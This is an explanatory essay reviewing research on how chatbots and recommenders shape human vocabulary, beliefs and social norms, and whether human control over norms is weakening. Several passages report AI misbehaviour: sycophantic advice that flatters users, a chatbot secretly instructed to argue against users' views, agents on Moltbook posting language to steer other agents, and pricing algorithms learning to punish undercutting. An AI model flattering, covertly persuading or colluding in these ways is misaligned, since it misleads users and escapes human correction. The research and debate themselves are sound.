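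Authors who paste ChatGPT's text into an article can publish words they would never say. In unscripted conversation, speakers have to find their own words, so Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched podcasts for ChatGPT's vocabulary. The July 2026 version covers 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 episodes. They trained software on human ratings of hesitations, repetitions and filler words, then used it to remove episodes that sounded scripted.

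To find out which words ChatGPT favours, researchers had several of OpenAI's GPT models polish older texts and compared how often each word appeared before and after. "Delve" had the largest increase, or close to it. To estimate how often podcasters would have used "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They chose the weights so that the mixture matched the use of "delve" as closely as possible in the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

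In a simplified example, "delve" appears in 15 of every 1,000 episodes before the release, "kettle" in 10 and "garden" in 30. A mixture of 75 per cent "kettle" and 25 per cent "garden" also gives 15 (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30). If "kettle" later rises to 12 and "garden" stays at 30, the mixture predicts 16.5 for "delve". An actual figure of 22 would be a third higher than predicted.

In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" was about 44 per cent above its synthetic control between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95 per cent confidence interval 22 to 63). It was about 30 per cent higher than expected in business and education, and slightly lower in sport. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly, while two clearly became rarer. When the researchers repeated the analysis using 28 earlier months as false release dates, they found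 no such rise.

*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar change at machine-learning conferences, where words such as "significant" became more common in both abstracts and talks. The podcasts are stronger evidence that speakers had adopted the words in their own speech, because conference speakers may read from notes that a chatbot has edited.

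Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the synthetic control, by 15 per cent in science and technology and by 35 per cent in a sample from all categories. By then the word was well known as a sign of machine writing, and OpenAI's newer models tended to remove it from texts they edited. Speakers may have avoided it to escape suspicion, or they may have come across it less often. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected.

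The podcasts cannot show whether speakers learned these words from a chatbot or from other people. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. The researchers had assigned the synonyms at random, so the difference is the chatbot's effect. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

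People pick up words from human partners about as much as they do from chatbots. But a person who says "mug" influences only a few listeners, whereas a chatbot that says it pushes all its users toward the same word. The test took place minutes after the game and used words that people could swap with no downside, so it shows how easily people adopt a word but not how long they keep it.

### More uniform writing

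People could adopt a few new words without their writing becoming more alike. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, measured the variety of writing styles in more than 880,000 texts. The researchers scored the complexity of each text and calculated the variance of the scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean. If everyone wrote with the same complexity, the variance would be zero.

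After ChatGPT's release, the variance fell in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. In the stories and abstracts, growth in machine-written text helped to predict later falls in variance. This evidence is correlational, and variance in the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT. For Reddit, the researchers allowed for delays of up to 20 months but had only 83 months of data, which makes it easier to find a pattern by chance.

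The study's best-known figure, a 21 to 50 per cent reduction in variance, comes from a controlled test. The researchers took Reddit stories and abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 polish or rephrase them. When GPT-3.5 rephrased the stories, for example, the variance fell by 31 per cent, from 0.0091 to 0.0063, while the meaning hardly changed. The variance rose, however, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. The figure describes texts that people give to a model, so the convergence of writing on Reddit as a whole also depends on how many people do this.

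The rewriting also removed clues about the authors. Software that guessed an author's age group scored 0.351 on the original texts, where 1 would be perfect, and 0.260 on the rewritten ones, hardly better than the 0.244 expected from random guessing. After the rewriting, it more often mistook authors for older people or Democrats, so the models were making everyone's style more like that of a particular kind of writer.

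### A narrower range of claims

Chatbots may also narrow what people learn about a subject. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, with 200 differently worded prompts for each topic, and split the answers into 70 million separate claims. They measured variety with a formula from ecology:

D = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

Here p is the share of claims that make a given point. If four points are equally common, D is 4. If one of them accounts for 70 per cent of the claims and the other three for 10 per cent each, D is 2.6.

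The most varied model, OpenAI's GPT-5, averaged 2,621, while the top 40 results of a Google search averaged 3,110, or 18.7 per cent more. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7 per cent less varied than Google, but by these averages it is 15.7 per cent less varied.

The gap has been closing. Variety increased over three years in every family of models tested except Alibaba's Qwen, and it was greater when a model could draw on web pages. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. The comparison pools far more text than any user would read, so it describes what a population can encounter rather than what one person sees. Greater variety is not always an improvement, because D counts false claims the same as true ones.

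Wright and colleagues compared models' English answers about eight countries with English Wikipedia and with Wikipedia in the local language. For five of the countries, the answers overlapped more with English Wikipedia. Someone who relies on a chatbot may therefore learn how English speakers describe another country's history and miss how its own people describe it.

### How people learn a machine's bias

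In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sad, so choosing "sad" more than half the time indicated bias. People chose it 53 per cent of the time, and an image-recognition program trained on their answers chose it 65 per cent of the time.

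The program amplified the bias because people's answers were unreliable. In the extreme case, the answers are unrelated to the faces, but 53 per cent of them are "sad". A program that always answers "sad" will match 53 per cent of the answers. One that answers "sad" at random for 53 per cent of the sets will match only 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2 per cent. Training for accuracy therefore favours the constant answer, and when the researchers trained a program on such random labels, it classified every set as sad. When the labels were accurate apart from the same small bias, the program did not amplify that bias.

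A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces, and saw the program's answer after giving each of their own. The share of their first answers that were "sad" rose from 51 per cent in the first block of trials to 61 per cent in the last. There was no such rise when participants saw other people's answers instead. When the researchers presented the program as a human participant, the share reached only 55 per cent, so the effect depended on who people thought was answering as well as on the answers themselves.

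In a similar task with moving dots, an accurate program made people's own estimates more accurate. In the experiments with faces, Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the program on the judgements of people it had influenced, so they covered only one cycle of the feedback loop. They also did not test how long the bias lasted.

Another of their experiments dealt more directly with social expectations. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85 per cent of the results showed white men. Before seeing these pictures, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32 per cent of the time. After seeing them, three at a time for a second and a half, they did so 38 per cent of the time. The share did not rise in a group that saw abstract patterns instead.

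### Help with writing and advice about quarrels

People who write with a chatbot may come to agree with what it helps them write. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an experiment in which the assistant favoured one side of a debate, and both the writers' arguments and the opinions they reported afterwards shifted towards that side. In another experiment, automatic suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. In a third, ideas from a model made people's stories more creative, according to readers, but also more alike. Experiments like these usually end with the session, so they cannot show whether the effects last or spread to other people.

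Advice about personal conflicts bears more directly on norms, because people expect one another to apologise and make amends. Cheng and colleagues studied such advice in a 2026 paper in *Science*. According to the summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, they found that leading models often give sycophantic replies, which flatter users or side with them. Such replies can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Users still trusted and preferred the models that gave them, so a company that trains its chatbot on users' approval will tend to reinforce the habit. The norm itself would weaken only if people also stopped expecting apologies from others.

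### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

If chatbots influence people so easily, a company might be able to change opinions just by giving its chatbot hidden instructions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this on 3,160 American voters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built their own chatbot and paid people to use it regularly for whatever they liked.

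Four weeks into an eight-week study, researchers instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
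|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for the shift in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

One reason for the small effect is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the covert group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to make it come up more often. This cannot be the whole explanation, because even among people who did receive a covert argument, the estimated shift was only 0.068 standard deviations. A typical covert conversation contained about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

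Timing may also have contributed, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099. Even the covert arguments hurt the chatbot's provider, since users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

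The experiment is good evidence that a company would struggle to push a single opinion quietly. It is less informative about habits that chatbots share, because the control group used the same chatbot without the hidden instructions. Any effect of its ordinary vocabulary, flattery or way of framing a question would have been the same in both groups, so it would not appear in the comparison. These habits are also present in every reply, whatever the subject, whereas a chatbot can argue about basic income only when a conversation allows it.

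### When models train on model output

The words and opinions that people pick up from chatbots can end up in the training data of later models, along with text that chatbots wrote. If each new model trains on the output of the one before, performance gradually degrades, which researchers call model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes this mainly to the progressive loss of information about the original human data.

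When models train on the output of other models, rare features disappear first. Suppose a regional expression occurs in one sentence out of 100, and a model reproduces this frequency exactly. A second model then trains on 100 sentences from the first. The chance that none of them contains the expression is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If that happens, the second model will never produce it, and neither will any later model that trains only on its predecessor's output.

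Developers can prevent this by keeping the human data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurs if machine text is added to the original data instead of replacing it. In the example, the original 100 sentences would stay in the training set, so the expression could not vanish, but after nine rounds that each add 100 machine-written sentences, it might occur only once in 1,000. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a training set can accumulate so much machine text that the final model performs worse than one trained only on real data.

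Developers can also add new human data in every round, which brings back expressions that the models have lost, but only if people still use them. Yakura and colleagues warn that human language is no longer an independent anchor if speakers adopt the models' words. If people in the region replaced their own expression with the chatbot's standard one, new human text would not bring the regional expression back. Comparing the model with that text would not reveal the loss either, because both would have changed in the same way.

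### Conventions among language models

Language models can also influence each other when they work in groups. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), by Ashery and colleagues, describes experiments in which paired models each chose a name from a list and were rewarded if their choices matched. Each model had only a record of its own recent games, yet the whole group settled on one name.

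Groups settled on some names more often than others, even when individual models had shown no preference among them. A few models that always used a different name could also get a group to adopt it. A company that tests its models one at a time could therefore miss a bias that develops only when they interact.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes tests for whether a regularity of this kind is a norm. The agents' behaviour has to become more uniform because they reward or punish one another, and a similar group must be able to settle on a different behaviour. High-speed trading fails the last test, because competition drives every market towards the fastest technology available. A better candidate is a simulated market in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high and to punish undercutting with temporary price wars. The algorithms settled on different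 prices across 1,000 runs with identical settings.

A shared name is a convention rather than a social norm by Bicchieri's definition, because each model is rewarded immediately for matching. Anagnou and Salge add that researchers who build this reward into an experiment cannot learn what models would enforce on one another without it.

### From common words to expected ones

Most of the evidence that chatbots change human language concerns single words. Liapis and Panagopoulos rank the evidence by how deep the change goes:

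| What would change | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Podcasters say "delve" more often | Substantial for academic, institutional and spoken English |
| Phrases and genres | Abstracts follow the same template | Emerging |
| Framing and arguments | Writers adopt their assistant's side of a debate | Experiments, mostly limited to one session |
| Concepts | Schools define good work differently | None |
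| Norms | Teachers correct pupils who don't use the chatbot's phrase | No systematic evidence |

The spread of "delve" shows that people adopt a chatbot's words and keep them for a time. A norm would also require them to expect the same of others, and the synonym experiment suggests that they usually do not. Nearly all participants did not notice the chatbot's word choices, and people cannot hold one another to a pattern that none of them has noticed.

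Social expectations about "delve" formed only after people had learned to recognise it as machine language, and those expectations discouraged its use. Liapis and Panagopoulos report that its use in scientific abstracts also fell markedly after it became known as typical of ChatGPT. If writers and speakers dropped the word because they feared others would think less of them, the vocabulary studies have found traces of a norm against sounding like a chatbot. Word counts alone cannot confirm this, because they don't show why people stopped using the word.

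The marking guide would be a better place to look for a norm. Researchers could compare schools that allow chatbots with schools that ban them, record when each phrase enters the guide, and ask pupils whether they expect to lose marks for leaving it out.

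## How human control over norms weakens

A pupil who loses marks for leaving out a chatbot's phrase can complain, and if enough pupils do, the school may rewrite its marking guide. People with no formal authority change norms in this way all the time. The argument that automated systems weaken this control has five premises and a conclusion:

1. People keep norms roughly in line with what they want by noticing them, objecting to them, praising or punishing one another, and leaving groups whose norms they dislike.
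2. When software helps to make a behaviour normal, nobody has decided that it should be, so people who object have nobody to hold responsible.
3. The change is gradual, so people may not notice it.
4. The systems also influence the judgement of their users and overseers.
5. Leaving costs more as more of social life comes to depend on the systems.
6. People therefore lose much of their ability to correct norms, although nobody has taken it from them.

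A great deal depends on noticing, because people who are unaware of a norm have no reason to object to it or to leave.

### How people correct norms

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines norms by how people react to behaviour. In the paper, a "sanction" is any words or actions that convey approval or disapproval, from a compliment to a ban. A behaviour is a norm if people across a large group habitually encourage it or discourage its opposite. Bicchieri defines norms by expectations instead, but the two definitions are compatible because people learn what others expect largely from what others praise and condemn. Under both definitions, one person can rarely change a norm, but a group can if enough members change how they react.

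Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower kind of correction in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Beliefs and practices compete to spread, and so far they have always needed people to carry them. A practice that badly harms its community tends to disappear when that community loses out to others, though this check has never been perfect. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove it, because AI is the first technology that could replace people in every role they play in culture, including making things, passing them on and choosing among them. A practice could then spread without benefiting the people it affects.

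An early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney shows that a pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily. But people made it famous, and human correction also worked, since companies now usually adjust their products to suppress it.

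Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes but has less influence on society as a whole. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer understand the culture that surrounds them, or it actively harms them. Nothing in the experiments on feeds and chatbots comes close to absolute disempowerment.

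*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the place where disempowerment would start, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. A change in culture could therefore weaken the means of correcting that change. But the paper overstates the evidence when it presents it as established that recommenders have radicalised politics and shifted elections. The experiments on Facebook and X found effects on attitudes that ranged from undetectable to modest.

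The first premise also overstates how much control people have over norms. The landlords were all willing to rent to unmarried couples, but they underestimated how many other landlords were. A group can keep a norm that hardly any of its members want, because nobody knows what the others think. Human control over norms was therefore already unreliable, even if automated systems weaken it further.

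### Whom to blame and what to notice

Nobody decided that parents should bring boards to the school gate, but someone may still be able to respond to a complaint about it. Political parties told Facebook's researchers that its ranking rewarded attacks, and the company later reduced some of the rewards for provocative posts. Unlike most parents, the parties had staff to watch how each post performed and could speak to people inside the company.

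How hard it is to object also depends on how an institution uses its software. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, imagine two workplaces where the same system recommends who should do which task. In one, staff can question a recommendation before a manager decides whether to adopt it. In the other, the recommendation takes effect by default, and employees have to justify any departure from it. The second workplace has given the software more authority without changing its code. In such cases, employees can identify the people who set the rules and hold them responsible.

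Kulveit and colleagues' premise that change is too gradual to notice is in tension with their expectation that AI will speed up cultural change. They worry that faster change would leave people less time to develop "cultural antibodies", the habits by which a society recognises and resists new dangers. Both claims could be true if each person's surroundings changed slightly from week to week while the total change outpaced research and law. But an argument that treats both slow and fast change as a danger is hard to test.

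People soon came to see "delve" as a sign of machine writing, which suggests that they can quickly notice a pattern that is easy to name. A shift in how often parents feel obliged to do something is much harder to spot, and it can happen while a company's accuracy checks show steady improvement.

### Influence on the people who would object

*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) emphasises that the participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiments did not realise how much the AI had influenced their judgements. When people learn from one another, they can usually tell whom they are copying, and can stop if they lose respect for that person. If they do not know where a judgement came from, losing respect for its source will not prompt them to reconsider it.

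To study how often people hand their judgement over to a chatbot, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which is made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, and for ones in which users left moral judgements, or decisions that depended on their own values, to the chatbot. In some of these, the chatbot labelled a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic". In others, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged. Some later regretted this, saying things like "it wasn't me".

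Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The researchers could usually measure only the potential for harm, because they could not see what users did afterwards. In conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could reflect a change in who gave ratings.

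Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so a company that relied on approval to detect the problem would have been misled. Automated scoring was also unreliable. Sharma and colleagues used artificial prompts to test a preference model, which scores replies during a chatbot's training. It sometimes preferred replies with more potential for disempowerment, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. There is much less evidence about human overseers, and none of these studies measured whether using such systems affects the judgement of the people who approve changes to them.

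A system can also weaken a norm without persuading anyone. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and repeatedly had to coordinate. Steering assistance made drivers less likely to give way to a partner who had given way to them, and this continued after the researchers switched it off. The assistance had taken over at the moments when one driver would normally give way and the other would learn to do the same. Yasseri and colleagues caution that this lasting effect is not yet a stable norm, which would also require shared expectations and reinforcement over many encounters.

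### An assistant tied to its user's past

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind show mathematically how a personal assistant could hold people back without their noticing. They represent values as positions in a space, where the distance between two positions shows how much the values differ.

Suppose a man's ideas about sharing housework are changing as he and his partner change jobs. His assistant plans the week and drafts his messages from a record of what he used to want. The model has three moving positions. V stands for the user's present values, M for the assistant's record of them, and E for the values that would serve him best under current conditions, which the paper calls the environment. At each step:

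change in V = w(E − V) + α(M − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The symbol w is the rate at which experience moves the user towards E, α is the strength of the assistant's pull towards its record, and λ is the rate at which the assistant updates that record. The environment moves at a constant speed v.

After a while, all three move at speed v and the distances between them stop changing. For the record to move at speed v, λ times the gap between user and record must equal v, so the gap is v/λ. The user moves at the same speed only if the pull of experience also makes up for the pull of the assistant:

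w × lag = v + α × v/λ

Solving this for the user's distance behind the environment gives

lag = v(α + λ)/(λw)

The table below uses the paper's default values of v = 0.002, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. The last column shows how well the user's values serve him, calculated with the paper's formula, e^(−2 × lag²).

| Assistant's pull (α) | User's lag | Steps behind | Gap between user and assistant | Benefit from the user's values (maximum 1) |
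|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.997 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 | 0.02 | 0.987 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 120 | 0.02 | 0.891 |

Even without any pull from the assistant, the user is 20 steps behind because learning takes time. A strong pull makes the delay six times as long. The gap between user and assistant stays at 0.02 in every case, so the assistant always seems to understand him equally well. In the model, people use an assistant less when its record no longer matches their values, but at this gap they still have a 99.8 per cent chance of using it. The user gets no warning because he compares the assistant with himself, and both have fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this the trust trap.

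Flattery can hide a larger gap. If the assistant updated its record only a tenth as fast, the gap would be 0.2 and the chance of use would fall to 82 per cent. If flattery then hid nine tenths of the penalty for a poor match, the chance would rise back to 98 per cent.

In another version of the model, the environment also responds to people, as schools and employers do when they adapt to what the public values. The user's delay then slows the institutions too, an effect the paper calls double stagnation. If institutions respond at the same rate as users learn, the environment moves at half its original speed when α is 0, a third when α is 0.1, and a seventh when α is 0.5.

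Tomašev and colleagues describe these delays as value lock-in, in which people's values stop adapting or adapt much more slowly because a system ties them to the past. The basic equations produce only the slower adaptation. If the environment changes suddenly and then stays still, the record eventually catches up with the user and the pull disappears. The user's remaining distance halves about every 14 steps with no pull, and eventually about every 89 steps with a pull of 0.5. Such a delay could still matter a great deal to someone living through it.

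### Whether catching up is good

In the model, one set of values is best for the environment, and people are better off the closer they come to it. Someone who rejected an unjust norm that everyone around her accepted would therefore count as poorly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a society can also move in a harmful direction, for example by eroding the protection of human rights. An assistant that kept its user 120 steps behind such a change would do some good. The mathematics supports the claim that such an assistant slows change, but judging whether the delay is a loss requires looking outside the model.

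The same problem affects one of the paper's remedies, which reduces the assistant's pull whenever the user falls behind the environment. To apply it, a company would have to estimate which values currently suit people best. Updating the record more often does not require that estimate, and with λ at 0.5 it reduces the lag under the strong pull from 0.24 to 0.08.

No one has measured α for a real assistant. The covert arguments that Velez and colleagues tested hardly changed attitudes, although an assistant that handles someone's daily affairs might have more influence. The model also assumes that each assistant pulls its user towards that user's own past, whereas the evidence on chatbots' language suggests that they pull all users in a similar direction. Tomašev and colleagues consider this possibility in an extension of the model where developers set values for every assistant. In that version,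 groups become more alike even without strong social influence.

People can produce the same result without any assistants. Suppose one of two equally large groups would do best with a value of +1 and the other with −1. If the two groups influence each other strongly enough, the model predicts that everyone will end up at 0, which suits neither group.

### When beliefs return as evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a chatbot can lock a whole population into a false belief through double counting. In the proposed loop, users tell a chatbot what they think, the company trains it on what they say, and the chatbot repeats these views to users. They take this as independent confirmation and become more confident, and the next round of training picks up their greater confidence.

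In the mathematical version, a group of users tries to estimate an unknown quantity from noisy observations. Let a be the weight the chatbot gives to each user's reported belief, and b the weight each user gives to the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence at face value. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group almost certainly fails to reach the truth if

number of users × a × b > 1

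With 100 users, weights of just over 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. The echoes then grow exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so chance errors in the earliest observations outweigh everything people learn later. Below the threshold, the echoes fade and the group learns the truth as its observations accumulate.

The proof requires that users never correct for the echo. Qiu and colleagues mention that people usually give each voice less weight in a larger group, which could keep the product below 1 even with millions of users. The model also assumes a true answer, but a norm often has none beyond what people expect of each other. Lock-in would then mean that a group became certain of an expectation that began by accident.

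They also ran simulations with 100 agents, all played by a small language model from OpenAI. The agents started with differing views taken from Reddit on four topics, including whether a falling population is good for young people. In each round, they consulted an "authority" that had learned its view from theirs. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the mechanism can work in ordinary language, but the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority.

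The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a year-long record of 167,062 people using a website that gave access to OpenAI's models. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured their variety, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the loop narrows people's ideas, variety should start to fall faster when a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one. The trend turned downwards at all three such dates, though for one of them the result depended on how the researchers measured variety. Among the most active users, all six versions of the analysis showed a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Over the whole year, the variety of value-related concepts fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5.

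A new version of a model has newer training data, but it may also be better at certain tasks or refuse different requests, which could change what people ask about. The researchers say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred. The WildChat data are therefore an early sign that something changes when a company updates its model, but not good evidence that people's beliefs are becoming fixed.

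### The cost of leaving

People can escape a norm by moving to a group with different ones. Economists call this voting with one's feet, and it gives communities a reason to keep their rules tolerable. Leibo and colleagues hope that many communities will each run their own AI systems, so that people can choose among them. But they doubt that people could move freely, because those with close ties to a community would lose them by leaving. Kulveit and colleagues add that leaving a system becomes harder as others adopt it. They expect that people may need AI to take part in some areas of culture, much as they already need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

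Many people leave platforms, as X users did when they moved to Bluesky in 2024, but the newcomers' slightly greater moral outrage suggests that they may have brought some habits with them. On X, people who switched off the algorithm still saw accounts they had followed while it was on. Leaving a platform limits its direct influence, but neighbours can still enforce a norm. A parent who deletes a social media account will still meet other parents with boards at the school gate.

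Users who stay can sometimes create new sanctions. Leibo and colleagues describe BlockTogether, a service through which people shared lists of accounts to block. Such tools became important during Gamergate, a harassment campaign, when platforms' own moderation did not meet demand. Blocking works well against identifiable harassers but is much less useful against a ranking system that makes many people slightly more hostile.

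### Norms that machines enforce on one another

Leibo and colleagues warn about settings where only machines impose sanctions, because sanctions keep norms connected to people's wishes. AI systems learn norms from human data but copy them imperfectly. If some of these variations spread because they help the systems communicate, norms will begin to evolve among machines. The systems might enforce these norms by restricting one another's access to data or computing power. If people cannot sanction the machines, their norms could become "untethered from human values" and then influence people through the text that machines publish.

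Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gives some idea of how human control over norms might begin to weaken. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) cites an analysis, *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), in which 18.4 per cent of posts contained language meant to get other agents to act. The analysis found that, without human moderation, potentially risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that enforced a norm. *MoltNet* (2026) examined what happened when posts from an automated protocol spread into communities on other subjects. Among communities that discussed the posts, agents complained in 21 of the 30 affected ones and 30 of 60 unaffected ones.

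These results are mildly reassuring, since the agents objected to some of the things people would object to. But language models are trained on many human objections and may just be reproducing them. The studies do not show whether a complaint changed what any agent did next, or whether the agents' norms would stay close to human ones over many generations of training.

Leibo and colleagues consider machine-only societies unlikely on Earth because human politics and institutions are well established. They expect mixed societies in which people may keep the more powerful positions, but think human control seems limited in the long run. People can also punish the owners of machines. The pricing algorithms that learned to punish undercutting did so in a simulation, whereas a real company using them would have to deal with customers, competitors and courts. The warning about weakening human control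 applies most clearly to machines whose owners nobody can identify.

### Whether people ever had this control

No one has ever controlled norms, and most arose without a plan. Printers, broadcasters and advertisers also influenced what people considered normal, often with less competition than a feed faces today. Recommenders and chatbots have not reduced human control over norms if control means that someone approves a norm before it spreads.

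Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier technologies carried culture between people but could not replace them. A printing press could make a pamphlet common, but people still had to write it, read it and decide whether to pass it on. This difference applies to chatbots, which now write much of what people read, but less to recommenders, which mostly select things that people have made. Recommenders instead personalise what people see. Readers of a newspaper all saw the same front page and could argue about it, while two users of a feed may never find out that they saw different things. The historical objection refutes the claim that people once governed norms deliberately, but it does not show that they can notice and discuss a personalised influence as easily as a shared one.

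Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader criticism that scenarios like *Gradual Disempowerment* include the feedback that strengthens a trend but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition. They therefore describe a society that slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition", which rarely happens in history. People also respond to what they expect a technology to do, so a widely believed warning can help prevent the outcome it describes.

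Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this. They argue that companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that those who resist AI will lose out to competitors who adopt it. These pressures would make resistance harder but would not necessarily defeat it. A Californian city banned predictive policing, X changed its payments after they rewarded spam, and writers dropped "delve". In each case, people corrected the feedback loop once they recognised a specific problem. These cases are evidence against a general loss of control, but they support the narrower claim that correction tends to come late and to miss changes that are hard to see.

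### Small effects and free choices

Most measured effects are small. The five new ranking algorithms that Stray and colleagues tested barely reduced polarisation, and severe cases in Claude's conversations were rare. If these systems controlled people's norms, experiments with thousands of participants should have found larger effects.

A small average shift can still matter if many people are close to a threshold. Experiments that compare two groups also cannot detect an influence that affects both equally, so they could miss a large effect, but that possibility is no reason to believe one exists. Until researchers vary these systems for whole communities, small effects remain the best estimate for what they have tested.

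People also decide for themselves what to adopt. Jedlička takes up the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology with an open door that people may or may not go through. No recommender forces a parent to make a board, but once other parents expect one, going without it brings a disadvantage that did not exist before. Each parent may choose freely and still prefer that the practice had never started. The Spanish parties that disliked attacking their opponents were in a similar position. Free choices can therefore lead to an outcome that few people wanted, but because the choices are free, people can also change the outcome by acting together.

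### Norms that deserve to go

Some inherited norms are cruel or based on a mistake, and software that disrupts them may help people. A feed that showed landlords how many others accepted unmarried couples could end discrimination against those couples within months. AI can also improve people's beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

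This is a good reason not to treat every change in norms as damage. But the concern about control remains, because ranking that happens to weaken a bad norm can weaken a good one in the same way, and people need to be able to tell which has happened and respond.

Deliberately disrupting norms raises the question of who decides. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* points out that a few companies and states hold most of the money, computing power and data needed to steer culture. Leibo and colleagues imagine a government that requires every chatbot to rebuke users for impolite language. They find the idea rather dystopian, but also cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that elected governments may legitimately try to change norms, such as through campaigns against smoking. Smokers knew about those campaigns, could dispute their claims, and could vote against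 the governments that paid for them. Users can contest a chatbot's rebukes in the same way only if they know who ordered them.

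## Ways of putting people back in charge of the loop

People cannot correct an influence they have not noticed, so the first remedy is to measure it. Once people know what a system is doing, users can adjust their own feeds, larger groups can help decide what a feed should favour, and governments can regulate the companies.

### Holdout groups

A platform can keep a small random group of users, called a holdout, on an older version of its system and compare them with everyone else. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop at which staff of seven large platforms compared what they had learned from holdouts and other tests. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before launch, but run holdouts for 6 to 12 months or longer.

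Running a test for longer can reverse its result. For one random group of users, Facebook removed some of the terms in its ranking formula that demote clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active overall. A team that relied on the one-month figure would have concluded that the terms reduced activity. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising.

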